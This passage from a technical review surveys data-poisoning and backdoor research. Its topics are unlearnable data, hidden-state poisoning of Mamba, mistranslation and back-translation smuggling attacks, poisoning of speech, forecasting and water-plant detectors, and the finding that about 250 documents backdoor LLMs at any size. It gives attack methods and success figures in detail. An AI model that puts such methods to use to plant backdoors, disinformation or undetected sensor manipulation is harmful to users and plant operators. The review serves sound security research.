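In universal-trigger poisoning, the attacker uses the same phrase in training and at test time. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, instead put ordinary adversarial images into the training set and left the test images unchanged. They wanted to lower the victim's accuracy on all clean images. This would let a company, for example, publish its users' photographs without making them useful for training.

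The exact version of this aim is a bilevel problem. Fowl and colleagues replaced it with

$$\max_{\delta}\ \sum_{i} \ell\left(f_{\theta_c}(x_i + \delta_i),\ y_i\right)$$

where $\theta_c$ are the fixed parameters of a model that they had trained on clean data. Each $\delta_i$ changes a pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, and the label $y_i$ remains that of the original image. Because the parameters are fixed, the attacker needs no mixed second derivative and no simulated training.

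Adversarial examples used as training data worked better than methods designed for poisoning. When Fowl and colleagues adversarially altered every training image in CIFAR-10, a new ResNet-18 trained on them reached 6.25 per cent accuracy on clean test images, compared with 94.56 per cent after clean training and 10 per cent for random guessing. Random noise of the same size left accuracy at 90.52 per cent. Gradient matching, a poisoning method they adapted to lower overall test accuracy, reduced it only to 53.67 per cent.

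Accuracy fell below chance because the poisoned samples kept their original labels. Suppose the attack changes a picture of a dog until the clean model classifies it as a cat. The picture still looks like a dog to a person, and its label in the training set is still "dog". But it now contains faint patterns that networks associate with cats, so the victim model learns to associate these patterns with the label "dog". Pictures of real cats contain the same patterns, so the victim model classifies them as dogs.

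Fowl and colleagues tested this explanation in two ways. First, they shifted the images in each class towards one other class, and the victim's errors on clean images reversed these pairs. If dogs were shifted towards "cat", for example, the victim tended to label clean cats as dogs. Second, they relabelled the poisoned images with the classes that the clean model assigned to them, so a shifted dog was now labelled "cat". Training on the relabelled images raised accuracy from 6.25 to 75.69 per cent, so the altered images contain useful information about the class they were shifted towards.

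The victim network fitted the poisoned images with 99.99 per cent accuracy but recognised only 6.16 per cent of the unaltered originals, so the clean images act as adversarial examples for this network.

The attack depends on poisoning nearly all the training data. When 90 per cent of the images were poisoned, accuracy was 85.34 per cent, slightly higher than the 82.30 per cent from training on the clean 10 per cent alone. When half were poisoned, the poisoned images made almost no difference. The poison thus made images useless for training but did little to damage what the network learned from the clean ones. A backdoor attack, by contrast, can work by poisoning 1 per cent of the data or less.

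### Unlearnable text

Fowl and colleagues altered training data to raise the loss of a fixed model, which can spoil the dataset by adding features that point to the wrong label. In the closest work on text, Li and colleagues had the same purpose but originally chose word replacements that lowered the training loss. These can also spoil a dataset, because they give the model an easy shortcut.

Such edits are harder to hide in text. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025) observes that they must disrupt learning while keeping the text readable and its meaning unchanged. The shortcut-based approach also assumes a small set of labels, each of which can have its own telltale word, but a language model fine-tuned to solve problems or follow instructions has no such set.

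*TextCloak* tested several earlier methods in this setting by fine-tuning the language model Qwen3-8B on six datasets of questions and tasks. Li and colleagues' word replacement reduced average accuracy by 1.9 percentage points. Appending five random tokens to each text reduced it by 2.7 points, more than any earlier method did.

*TextCloak*'s own method trains a second language model to rewrite the questions while leaving the answers unchanged. This generator produces several versions of each batch. The method fine-tunes a surrogate model on each version and measures its loss on clean questions. Reinforcement learning rewards the versions that lead to the highest loss and penalises those that change the meaning too much or read unnaturally. The method returns to the bilevel problem, which Fowl and colleagues had avoided by fixing the parameters, and simulates the victim's training for every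 candidate.

Average accuracy fell from 69.4 to 51.7 per cent, but the results varied greatly between datasets. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, it fell from 91.9 to 37.7 per cent, far below the 78.7 per cent the model scored without fine-tuning. On MATH it fell only from 38.5 to 34.5 per cent, still above the 20.7 per cent without fine-tuning. The rewritten text remained useful for training on three of the six datasets, so calling it "unlearnable" overstates the effect.

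Unlike the poisoned images, the rewritten text also harmed models trained mostly on clean data. When a fifth of the training samples were rewritten and the rest were clean questions from a similar dataset, accuracy on ARC-Challenge fell from 91.2 to 40.8 per cent. This drop is much harder to explain by a lack of useful data.

Part of the drop may come from models answering in the wrong format. Without fine-tuning, the language model Phi-4 scored 18.6 per cent on ARC-Challenge, below the roughly 25 per cent expected from guessing on four-option questions. The score must therefore depend partly on whether the model gives its choice in the expected format, and training on odd questions could change how it formats answers without removing any knowledge.

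The evidence that the rewriting preserves meaning is also weaker than it looks. *TextCloak* reports a similarity of 0.95 between original and rewritten texts, but it compares each question together with its answer, which is identical in both and so raises the score. However, three human annotators and three language models rated a sample of the rewritten texts as nearly as useful to readers as the originals.

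This differs from a direct text version of the image experiment, which would require altering each text until a fixed, clean model misclassified it, then training a new model on the altered texts with their original labels.

### Hidden state poisoning of Mamba

The attacks in *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* work at test time, through the prompt, despite their name. Mamba starts each new prompt with an empty state, so an attack does not affect later prompts.

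The attacks are still relevant to recurrent networks, because they exploit the same fading of old information that a backdoor in an LSTM has to overcome. Mamba updates its state by

$$h_t = \bar{A}_t h_{t-1} + \bar{B}_t x_t$$

The matrix $\bar{A}_t$ depends on the current token and does the work of a forget gate. Suppose that every token in the attacker's phrase shrinks the old state to at most a fraction $\rho$ of its size. After $L$ tokens, what remains of the old state $h$ is no larger than $\rho^L\|h\|$. If the last token adds something of size $m$, the new content outweighs the old once

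$$L > \frac{\log(\|h\|/m)}{-\log\rho}$$

If the old state is 20 times as large as $m$, five tokens are enough when $\rho = 0.5$, but 299 are needed when $\rho = 0.99$. In Mamba-2, a later version, every token shrinks the old state to some extent. Long stretches of ordinary text therefore satisfy the inequality too, so an attack needs tokens that shrink the state unusually fast.

*CLASP* (2026), which proposes a defence, describes the attack as shrinking the hidden state. However, the derivation shows only that the state's old content shrinks. The new tokens also add content, so the state as a whole may not shrink.

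*Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* placed a phrase after a scientific abstract, added more abstracts and then asked true-or-false questions about the first one. The phrases were in plain language, and most imitated a reply in which the model had lost its memory. Mamba's score fell by 62 per cent on average, but from only 0.242 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Its accuracy on clean prompts was 61.5 per cent. Five of the seven phrases lowered this by between 5.0 and 8.1 percentage points, and the other two had no statistically significant effect.

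A fake reply stating that the information was safe and would be kept lowered Mamba's score by 5.4 points, compared with 7.5 for a matching reply stating that it was deleted, so the model wasn't simply following an instruction to forget. SmolLM3-3B, a transformer of similar size, still scored almost perfectly with all seven phrases. However, it had been fine-tuned to follow instructions and Mamba had not, so the two models differ in more than architecture.

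State decay is probably only part of the explanation. The researchers also searched for and found phrases that made the state in Mamba's first block almost independent of the preceding text, but most of these harmed the answers less than the plain-language phrases did. Damage was more closely related to unusually large outputs in the middle blocks.

Jamba, a much larger model that combines Mamba blocks with attention, was almost unaffected by the plain-language phrases. But similar phrases made it more likely to follow malicious instructions hidden in its input, raising average attack success from 0.49 to 0.74. They also raised attack success from 0.40 to 0.51 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a transformer without Mamba's recurrent state, so overwritten memory may not account for all of Jamba's increase.

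### Whether robustness carries over

Removing poisoned samples does not protect a model from adversarial examples. Papernot and colleagues trained an LSTM on ordinary reviews, and an adversarial attack still changed its decision on every training review.

There is better evidence for the reverse, that adversarial training protects against poisoning. At each training step, the victim computes small changes that would make the current model err, then trains on the changed inputs with their correct labels. Fowl and colleagues also used adversarial examples with their original labels, but as poison. Adversarial training recomputes the changes as the model's parameters change, which trains the model to give the right answer for any small change to an input. The poisoned images are fixed, so the victim's model can fit them without learning to handle the unaltered versions.

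Adversarial training therefore worked well against this poison. A network that gives the same answer for every image within a small range of a poisoned one also gives that answer for the clean original. In Fowl and colleagues' test, adversarial training raised accuracy from about 7 to 83.01 per cent, compared with 94.56 per cent from clean data. The loss of accuracy can be much larger on harder tasks. Fowl and colleagues cite a ResNet-50 whose ImageNet accuracy falls from 76.13 to 47.91 per cent under adversarial training, even without poison.

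Findings conflict on whether making a model robust to adversarial examples also protects it from backdoors. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021), a backdoor worked every time after ordinary training, but adversarial training kept its success rate at or below 5 per cent. The network's training error rose with the share of corrupted data, which suggests that it did not learn many of the poisoned samples. But *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) reports that five earlier studies found that robustness to certain adversarial attacks may make a model more vulnerable to backdoors. *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2024) says that researchers who used adversarial training against backdoors had not examined how the two attacks are connected.

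Both findings could be correct for different triggers. Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore image changes up to a certain size, including triggers within that limit. The network can still learn to respond to a trigger that makes a larger or different kind of change.

On text, adversarial training was the most effective countermeasure *TextCloak* tested, but the rewritten questions still harmed the models. That experiment did not involve a backdoor. Training a model to withstand small changes to existing words gives little reason to expect protection against a trigger like Dai and Chen's, which instead adds 5 to 15 words to a review.

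## Attacks on speech recognition, translation and forecasting

Most of the attacks described so far change a single label. When a model outputs a sequence, an attacker may have to change several consecutive steps to produce one wrong word. Suppose a spoken word lasts six frames of audio, and the attacker can change how the network classifies each frame with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others. The probability of changing all six is $0.9^6$, or 53 per cent. A decoder that combines the frames may still output the wrong word if the attack fails on one or two of them, but it may also reject a sequence of states that fits no word.

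Correct samples also counteract the poisoned ones, as they did when the trigger in a film review was a common word. A set of spoken digits contains many correct recordings of EIGHT, and a translation corpus may contain thousands of correct translations of the targeted phrase. The attacker has to outweigh these samples even if they are a small part of the dataset.

### Changing one word in a speech recogniser

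Aghakhani and colleagues use a method called VenoMave to attack a hybrid speech recogniser. The recogniser's neural network is a small feed-forward one with two or three hidden layers. Neither this network nor the hidden Markov model that uses its scores is recurrent.

In the paper's running example, the attacker wants a recording of "382" to be transcribed as "392". The Markov model describes EIGHT with five states and NINE with three, and the spoken EIGHT lasts six frames. The attacker first assigns a state of NINE to each of these frames, choosing a valid sequence that resembles real recordings of NINE. The middle state of NINE is three times as common in the training data as the first state, so it gets more of the six frames. Allocating frames this way worked better than dividing them evenly.

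For each frame, the attacker then selects training frames that already carry the wanted state, for example from real recordings of NINE. If the target frame's original state is $Y$, the number of poison frames is

$$P_Y = \mathrm{freq}(Y)\cdot r_p$$

where $\mathrm{freq}(Y)$ is how often $Y$ occurs in the training data and $r_p$ is the attacker's budget. With a budget of 0.005, a state that occurs 2,000 times needs ten poison frames. The count depends on the original state because correct frames of that state lie close to the target frame and pull the victim's decision the right way.

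Finally, the attacker alters the poison frames. A frame's features are the output of the network's last hidden layer. Let $t_m$ be the target frame's features in surrogate model $m$, and $a_m$ the average of its poison frames' features in the same model. With $M$ surrogates, the attacker minimises

$$\frac{1}{2M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{\|t_m-a_m\|^2}{\|t_m\|^2}$$

This moves the average of the poison frames towards the target frame in the surrogates' feature space, so no single poison frame has to resemble the target.

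The average is enough because the network's last layer is linear. Suppose the trained victim scores the wanted state above every other state at each poison frame. The difference between the wanted state's score and any other state's score is also linear, so it is positive at the average of the poison frames too. A target frame at that average therefore receives the wanted state.

The argument applies to the victim's features, which the attacker doesn't know and which change when the victim trains on the poison. In every round, VenoMave therefore trains new surrogates from scratch on the current poisoned dataset, then alters the frames again. The surrogates' parameters are fixed within a round, so the attacker doesn't have to differentiate through a training step. The repeated training replaces that calculation and takes about three hours per attack.

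### How well the speech attack works

The main experiment used TIDIGITS, a set of recorded digit sequences with 8,623 training recordings. Aghakhani and colleagues picked 30 recordings of single digits and randomly chose a wrong digit for each. With eight surrogates, 26 of the 30 attacks succeeded. The experiment did not include targets like "382", where the attacked digit stands between others.

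The poisoned audio averaged 25.44 seconds of the 15,254-second training set, or 0.17 per cent. This counts only the altered stretches, which each last a fraction of a second and were spread over about 388 poisoned samples. If each sample is a separate recording, about 4.5 per cent of the recordings contained poisoned audio.

The success rate was 43 per cent with one surrogate instead of eight, and 77 per cent with two. With four or more surrogates, the rates differed by at most two attacks out of 30. Increasing the poisoned audio from 6 to 25 seconds raised the success rate from 23 to 87 per cent, but with 49 seconds it was 83 per cent.

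The search trains a trial victim after each round and stops as soon as that model makes the wanted mistake, so counting that mistake as the result could inflate the main success rate. The same poison succeeded in 80 to 87 per cent of cases against newly trained networks with other architectures and training settings. The rate was also 87 per cent when the rest of the victim's training data came from speakers the attacker had no recordings of. It was 80 per cent when the victim trained on both groups of speakers, perhaps because the extra clean recordings weakened the poison's effect. In all these tests, the attacker and the victim used the same kind of recogniser.

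Accuracy on clean recordings fell from 98.79 per cent without poison to 97.84 per cent with it, so word errors nearly doubled. Accuracy hardly varied with the amount of poison, at 97.85 per cent with 6 seconds and 97.76 per cent with 49. Some other difference in training may therefore explain most of the drop.

Aghakhani and colleagues repeated the attack on Speech Commands, a larger set of one-word recordings covering 35 words. The victim had four hidden layers and a Markov model with 350 states. They report 80 per cent success across 15 attacks with 0.14 per cent of the audio poisoned, but their table of individual attacks appears to show 11 successes, which would be 73 per cent.

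They also simulated playing the target recording through a loudspeaker in three rooms. The attack still succeeded in 33 to 73 per cent of cases, with lower success rates in rooms with longer echoes. The attacker had not accounted for the room when preparing the poison, so these figures may understate what is possible.

Aghakhani and colleagues asked 23 English speakers to transcribe some of the poisoned recordings to check whether they still matched their labels. The listeners gave the original label for 87 per cent. Some of the other 13 per cent may be ordinary mishearing, but the researchers accept that their poison is not always clean-label. In the altered frames, speech was only about 1.6 times as powerful as the added noise. Restricting the noise to less audible frequencies reduced the attack's success to 43 per cent at one setting and did not help the listeners, who then gave the original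 label for 85 per cent.

### Planting mistranslations on web pages

Wallace and colleagues, who used gradients to craft their attack on translation, assumed that the attacker could add sentence pairs to the training data. In *A Targeted Attack on Black-Box Neural Machine Translation with Parallel Data Poisoning*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested whether such pairs could enter the training data from the web. Their attack needs no gradients. The attacker takes a correct German-English pair that contains the trigger phrase, keeps the German sentence and changes the phrase in the English one. "Help refugees" might become "stop refugees", or "immigrants" might become "illegal immigrants". Anyone who later translates an ordinary German sentence containing that phrase triggers the backdoor.

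Developers collect much of their parallel data (sentences paired with their translations) with programs that find matching pages in two languages, align the sentences and discard poor matches. To test which poisoned sentence pairs would get through this process, Xu and colleagues downloaded 48 pairs of news pages from the UN Refugee Agency and inserted poisoned pairs into their copies. They then processed the copies with Bitextor, a program used to build one of the largest public parallel corpora, and applied a strict quality filter.

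On average, 35.2 per cent of the poisoned pairs passed the filter, compared with 42.3 per cent of the same pairs with correct translations. Xu and colleagues describe the poisoned pairs as only 7.1 per cent less likely to pass, but that figure is the difference in percentage points, and the relative reduction is about 17 per cent. Either way, the filter offered little protection. The pass rate was highest for sentences of 20 to 30 words, at 47.9 per cent, and only 17.3 per cent for those of 50 words or more. The test assumes that a crawler has already collected the attacker's pages.

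In most of their experiments, Xu and colleagues added the poisoned pairs directly to the training set. The victim model was a transformer trained on about 197,000 pairs. They counted an attack as successful only if the output contained the exact false translation. When the training data contained no correct translation of the trigger, 16 poisoned pairs gave a success rate of over 60 per cent for "help refugees". With 32 pairs, the rate was at least 65 per cent for both triggers.

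Correct translations made the attack harder. With 16 correct pairs for "immigrant" in the training data, the attacker needed about twice as many poisoned pairs to reach 80 per cent success. The success rate also depended on the number of pairs, not just the ratio of poisoned to correct ones. When the two numbers were equal, success was higher with 1,024 of each than with 16 of each, possibly because the model needs a minimum number of examples to learn the false phrase.

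The same competition appears in a much larger experiment. Xu and colleagues retrained a large transformer that had won a 2019 translation contest, using 29.6 million sentence pairs, 6,356 of which translated "immigrant" correctly.

| Poisoned pairs | Share of all pairs | Share of pairs with the trigger | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.0017% | 7% | 0.9% |
| 1,024 | 0.0035% | 14% | 15.6% |
| 2,048 | 0.0069% | 24% | 53.0% |
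| 4,096 | 0.014% | 39% | 87.3% |
| 8,192 | 0.028% | 56% | 96.4% |

The paper's text gives a success rate above 90 per cent with 4,096 pairs, but its table gives 87.3 per cent. The third column shows the attacker's task better than the second, which makes the attack look almost effortless. To succeed half the time, the attacker has to supply about a quarter of the training text about the phrase. For a rarely mentioned person or product, that might be a handful of sentences.

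Surprisingly, the model produced the false translation in 87 per cent of cases while correct translations still outnumbered it. One possible reason is that the poisoned and test sentences came from the same pool, so the poison resembled the test sentences more than many of the correct pairs did. Xu and colleagues also removed 3,512 correct pairs from the training data because they overlapped with this pool, which left fewer correct pairs to counteract the poison.

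The poisoning hardly affected overall translation quality. Researchers usually measure quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely the output's wording matches a reference translation. The poisoned models scored between 40.4 and 40.8, and the clean model scored 40.7. In the smaller experiments, BLEU rose on sentences about immigrants, because the poisoned pairs were good translations on the same subject except for the one phrase.

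Many developers start from a model that someone else has trained and fine-tune it on their own data. Poisoning the fine-tuning data with 32 pairs gave a success rate of nearly 80 per cent against the contest-winning model. Poisoning only the original training data worked badly if the victim then fine-tuned on clean pairs that included correct translations of the trigger. The success rate, averaged over attacks with 2 to 8,192 poisoned pairs, was then at most 3 per cent. Many of these attacks would probably have failed even without the fine-tuning, and the largest ones may have done better than the average.

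Xu and colleagues also compared architectures, in one of the few translation experiments to attack a recurrent model. An LSTM system with four encoder and four decoder layers was the hardest to poison, a convolutional system came next, and the transformer was the easiest at every number of poisoned pairs. The systems that were easier to poison also translated better, with BLEU scores of 25.2 for the LSTM, 26.9 for the convolutional system and 29.6 for the transformer. The researchers suggest that better models also learn false translations better, and Qi and colleagues suggested something similar for text classifiers.

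However, the measure of success favours this result. An attack counts as successful only if the model produces the exact phrase "illegal immigrants". A weaker translator that renders the German word as "migrants" or leaves it out would count as resistant, even if it had learned from the poison to add "illegal". It would help to compare how often each system translates the trigger correctly without poison.

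### Poison that passes through a second translator

Translation systems also train on monolingual text. In back-translation, the developer takes English sentences, has a reverse model translate them into German, and adds the resulting pairs to the training data for a German-English system. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Putting words into the system's mouth*, showed that an attacker can exploit this by posting only English sentences. The model they attacked was also a transformer.

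The simplest version inserts an insult or a false claim next to a name, for example "dopey Albert Einstein". But the reverse model will usually translate "dopey" too, so the pair is a faithful translation and the victim learns to write "dopey" when the German text contains the corresponding word. To attack ordinary German sentences about Einstein, the attacker needs pairs in which "dopey" appears only on the English side.

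Such pairs arise because translation models sometimes skip words. In Wang and colleagues' "smuggling attack", the attacker looks for English sentences in which the reverse model drops the inserted word. The attacker translates each candidate into German and keeps it only if the German contains the name, but no dictionary translation of the inserted word and no other word that an alignment program matches to the inserted word. Few sentences pass, so the attacker takes the opening of one that did, up to the name, and has a language model complete it in new ways. Most of the new sentences cause the same omission, and the attacker repeats the test to discard the rest.

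The first experiments used about 200,000 parallel pairs and 200,000 English sentences, with 1,024 poisoned sentences added. An attack succeeded on a test sentence if the output contained the inserted word.

| Inserted phrase | Simple insertion: sentences that lost the word in German | Simple insertion: success | Smuggling: success |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dopey Albert Einstein" | 6.8% | 68.8% | 50.4% |
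| "madman Van Gogh" | 19.4% | 91.8% | 92.9% |
| "wholesome cigarette" | 1.7% | 55.6% | 53.5% |
| "flat earth" | 3.1% | 2.6% | 40.1% |

Simple insertion worked surprisingly well for the first three phrases. Wang and colleagues explain that even a faithful pair makes the decoder more likely to write the inserted word next to the name, since it learns that the two go together in English. The few sentences in which the reverse model accidentally dropped the word may also explain much of the success. The cigarette attack had about 17 such sentences, roughly as many as Xu and colleagues needed for a phrase without correct translations. In a comparison of twelve inserted words, attacks succeeded more often with words that the reverse model dropped more often.

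"Earth" and "flat" are both common words, so the training data contained many correct examples, and only smuggling had a substantial effect. Smuggling also did better when the attacker could add only a few sentences. With 64 added sentences, simple insertion succeeded less than 10 per cent of the time for every phrase.

The attack was weaker when the inserted word came before the name than when it came after. The decoder generates text from left to right, so it could learn to produce the inserted word after the name, which was the same every time. A word inserted before the name followed text that varied from sentence to sentence.

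On a larger dataset of 5 million parallel pairs and 5 million English sentences, 1,024 simple insertions succeeded only 0.7 per cent of the time with "dopey Albert Einstein". Smuggling began to have an effect at 256 sentences. Wang and colleagues give 1,024 sentences as 0.02 per cent of the data, but this counts only the English sentences, and the share of the whole training set is 0.01 per cent. The attacker doesn't need the victim's reverse model, because choosing the sentences with Google Translate worked nearly as well, although a weaker translator gave weaker attacks.

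The researchers tried to limit the damage by repeating the clean parallel pairs several times in the training data, which reduces the weight of the English-only text. On the smaller dataset, this only partly protected the model and lowered its BLEU score by more than 2 points, from about 23. They attribute most of the drop to subject matter, because the parallel data were transcripts of talks, while the English-only text and the test set were news. On the larger dataset, the smuggling attack still succeeded 43 per cent of the time after they repeated the parallel data eight times.

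### Forecasting models

When a sequence consists of measurements, an attacker can use gradients to change the values directly instead of searching for tokens. A forecasting model trains by predicting later values in a series from earlier ones, so someone who controls a sensor controls both the inputs and the labels. Because the training samples are overlapping windows of one series, changing a single value changes several samples.

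In *Poisoning Attacks on Deep Learning based Wireless Traffic Prediction*, Zheng and Li attacked two models that predict the load on a mobile network. One was an LSTM and the other had a convolutional layer followed by an LSTM. A central server trained each model on records from 100 mobile cells in either Milan or Trentino. Twenty of the cells were malicious and could change every value they submitted by up to 20 per cent of the range of their own data. The attack aimed to raise the model's error on all cells.

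Each malicious cell has access only to its own records. If it altered all of them while simulating the server's training, its surrogate models would train only on poisoned data, whereas the real victim trains mostly on clean data. Zheng and Li therefore apply each sample's change with a probability of 0.2 at every step of the search. The attacker then adjusts the changes with the one-step approximation that Wallace and colleagues used, applied to two recurrent surrogates.

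The table gives the mean squared error on clean test data.

| Data | LSTM, clean | LSTM, poisoned | Convolution and LSTM, clean | Convolution and LSTM, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milan, text messages | 0.317 | 0.580 | 0.308 | 0.526 |
| Milan, calls | 0.065 | 0.162 | 0.064 | 0.130 |
| Milan, internet | 0.108 | 0.368 | 0.105 | 0.313 |
| Trentino, text messages | 2.008 | 3.596 | 2.032 | 5.114 |
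| Trentino, calls | 0.672 | 1.140 | 0.728 | 0.935 |
| Trentino, internet | 3.845 | 6.402 | 2.719 | 3.922 |

The LSTM's error rose by 66 to 240 per cent. The changes did more harm than random noise within the same limits, so the one-step gradient carries useful information in this network. The damage is moderate for an attacker who controls a fifth of the cells. Poison made with one of the two architectures also worked against the other, sometimes better than against the original. Both contain an LSTM, so this is a fairly easy test of transfer.

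The abstract also mentions an error more than $10^8$ times as high. That result comes from federated learning, where malicious cells sent manipulated model updates to the server. This is model poisoning, so the result does not measure the effect of altering records.

The poisoned records often fluctuated more than real traffic, so Zheng and Li added up the differences between neighbouring values in each sample and removed the samples with the largest totals. For the LSTM on Milan text messages, this filter reduced the error from 0.580 to 0.339, close to the 0.317 obtained with clean data. On Trentino calls, it raised the error from 1.140 to 1.537. The attacker had not tried to evade the filter, and smoother changes might get past it.

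More recent work on forecasters concentrates on backdoors. *Trojan Horse Hunt in Time Series Forecasting for Space Operations* (2025) describes a competition with poisoned models of spacecraft telemetry. The organisers added pairs of identical triggers to the training series at regular intervals. Each trigger was a pattern of 75 time steps added to the existing values. The second copy in each pair serves as a false label, training the model to forecast another copy of the pattern when it receives the trigger. The organisers checked that the poisoned model reacted to the trigger and a clean one did not.

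*BadTime* (2025) attacks long-term forecasts of many variables. The attacker chooses which samples and variables to poison, when the trigger appears and what it looks like. The method then alternates between optimising the trigger and optimising the model, so the attacker also needs control over training. This makes the attack closer to model poisoning in Fendley and colleagues' terms.

In *Beyond Immediate Activation* (2026), the attacker can put a time gap between the trigger and the false forecast it causes. In the experiments, the attacker didn't know the victim's architecture and inserted the target pattern at 3 per cent of time points, each time in 30 per cent of the variables. In tests on Autoformer, a transformer-based forecaster, with road-traffic data, the attack's best variant had a lower error than the earlier attack BackTime on one measure for attacked inputs, at 17.70 against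 20.04 for an upward target pattern and 15.50 against 19.14 for a rise followed by a fall. A simpler baseline did almost as well on this measure, at 17.73 and 15.73, but the best variant had the lowest error on clean data for both patterns.

### Industrial detectors that retrain on new data

Factories and waterworks use models to detect false sensor readings, and operators retrain these models as equipment and conditions change. In *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) examined how an attacker who controls one sensor could exploit this retraining. For example, the attacker might want to later report a low water level while a tank is full, so that it overflows without an alarm.

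The main model attacked was an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and tries to reconstruct it. It was not recurrent, because it used dense layers that read a short window of measurements at once. It learned to reconstruct normal data well and raised an alarm when the reconstruction error stayed above a threshold for several time steps.

Only readings that raise no alarm enter the new training data. The attacker therefore can't submit the planned false signal straight away and has to accustom the detector to it gradually. The simpler of two methods, interpolation, starts from a normal signal and moves towards the planned one, $x_a$, by

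$$x_{new} = x_{old} + \frac{r}{2}\,(x_a - x_{old})$$

with $r = 1$ at first. If $x_{new}$ raises an alarm, the attacker reduces $r$ and tries a smaller step. If not, the sample enters the training data, the operator retrains the detector, and the attacker continues from the new position. The method uses no gradients. The second method chooses each change with the back-gradient optimisation of Muñoz-González and colleagues. Both assume an attacker who knows the detector and can try samples on a copy of it.

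Kravchik and colleagues tested seven false signals on recordings from SWaT, a scaled-down water treatment plant. When the detector read two time steps at once, interpolation succeeded with all seven signals, using 1 to 11 poisoned samples. When it read 30 steps, interpolation succeeded with six, using 5 to 39 samples. Back-gradient optimisation succeeded with six signals at two steps and four at 30. Longer windows and lower alarm thresholds both made poisoning harder.

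On two other water-system datasets, BATADAL and WADI, back-gradient optimisation and interpolation both usually worked, although each failed once with windows of 30 steps. On artificial sine waves, back-gradient optimisation produced larger false signals with fewer samples than interpolation did. The researchers suggest that its small steps suit closely related signals, while interpolation's larger steps suit real sensors, whose signals are more loosely related.

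These sample counts are not comparable to those for text or speech. In the sine-wave tests, each poisoned sample covered two periods of the signal, and the original training set was only ten times as long as one such sample. Many attacks needed several times as much poisoned data as original data. To supply that much, an attacker would have to control the sensor for a long time, during which normal changes in the plant might undo the effect.

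The attack also depended on knowing the detector's architecture. Kravchik and colleagues tested poisoned data made for the autoencoder against a convolutional detector in 70 configurations, and the attack failed in all of them. The poisoned data reduced the convolutional detector's error on the false signal by a similar amount, but not enough to avoid an alarm.

A working plant poses a further difficulty because its controllers respond to false readings. If a sensor reports too high a flow, a controller may close a valve, which changes the levels that other sensors report. The recordings from SWaT can't show such reactions, so poison that goes unnoticed in them might still be noticed in a running plant. Kravchik and colleagues therefore also built attacks on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant with twenty controllers. Small and medium changes had little effect because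 the controllers corrected them, while large ones set off safety alarms and shut the plant down at once. Even before poisoning, the researchers had to search extensively for false readings that would cause a delayed shutdown, and the same reading could have a different outcome if it began at a slightly different time.

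## How many poisoned samples an attack needs

The successful attacks described so far poisoned from 0.001 per cent of the training data to nearly all of it. These rates help predict whether other attacks will succeed only if success depends on the share of poisoned data. If it depends on the number of poisoned samples instead, a larger training set gives no protection.

The difference matters most for language models, because developers train larger models on more text. Earlier experiments on pretraining assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1 per cent. In a corpus of 260 billion tokens, that is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. Few attackers could place that many documents, but placing a few hundred would be much easier.

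### The same 250 documents at four model sizes

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) kept the number of poisoned documents fixed while increasing the size of both the model and the corpus. They trained transformers with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, the "Chinchilla-optimal" ratio, which makes the best use of a given amount of computation. They also trained the two smaller models on half and twice that amount of text, giving eight combinations of model and corpus size. They tested each combination with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents scattered through the corpus, using three random seeds for each count, or 72 runs in all.

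The backdoor makes the model write gibberish after a trigger. To test whether it worked, Souly and colleagues added the trigger to 300 test prompts and compared the perplexity of the model's continuations with and without the trigger. They counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50, because the text was noticeably worse at that point.

The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training, but failed with 100.

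The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. That is 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's 260 billion training tokens and 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's usual 12 billion. If the required poisoning rate were the same for both models, an attack that needed 250 documents against the smallest would need about 5,400 against the largest.

In the other runs, model size and corpus size rise together, and larger models tend to learn more from each sample, which could hide a weakening effect of the extra clean text. In the runs with half and twice as much text, Souly and colleagues changed only the amount of clean text, and the attack worked about equally well, at least over that fourfold range.

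The experiment used only three document counts, so "near-constant" is compatible with some growth. The number needed could have risen from just over 100 for the smallest model to just under 250 for the largest without changing which attacks succeeded. If it grew as a power of corpus size, the exponent could be as high as 0.3. The training curves are better evidence than the success results that the number hardly grew. At the same point in training, every model had trained on about the same number of poisoned documents, and the backdoor appeared at similar points at all sizes, especially with 500 documents.

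### Why poison works less well when it shares a batch

To test how the distribution of poisoned samples affects the attack, Souly and colleagues resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a checkpoint about halfway through its 143,000 training steps. They used a new backdoor that makes the model switch from English to German. Over 300 steps of 1,024 samples each, they tried poisoning rates between 0.1 and 5 per cent. Success was similar after training on the same number of poisoned samples, even though runs with lower rates had used more clean text by then.

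In a closer comparison, poisoned samples made up 10, 25 or 50 per cent of each poisoned batch, and these batches appeared at every step, every second step or every fifth step. How often they appeared made little difference to the number of poisoned samples the attack needed, but the attack needed more when each poisoned batch had a higher proportion of poison.

Souly and colleagues conjecture that an attack succeeds only if the model takes a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data. All the gradients in a batch are computed from the same parameters, and the optimiser averages them into one step, so 512 similar poisoned samples in one batch mostly produce the same correction. If the attacker spreads these samples over ten batches, each later step starts from parameters that earlier poisoned samples have already changed.

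If an attack needed exactly ten poisoned steps, it would take about 1,020 poisoned samples at a density of 10 per cent per batch and 5,120 at 50 per cent. The measured increase was smaller because models needed slightly fewer steps when the batches were denser, so the extra samples in a batch had some effect. Souly and colleagues did not test the conjecture separately.

When poison is scattered through a large corpus, the number of poisoned samples is almost the same as the number of training steps that include one. If 250 poisoned samples fell at random among Pythia's 143,000 batches, nearly all of them would be the only poisoned sample in their batch.

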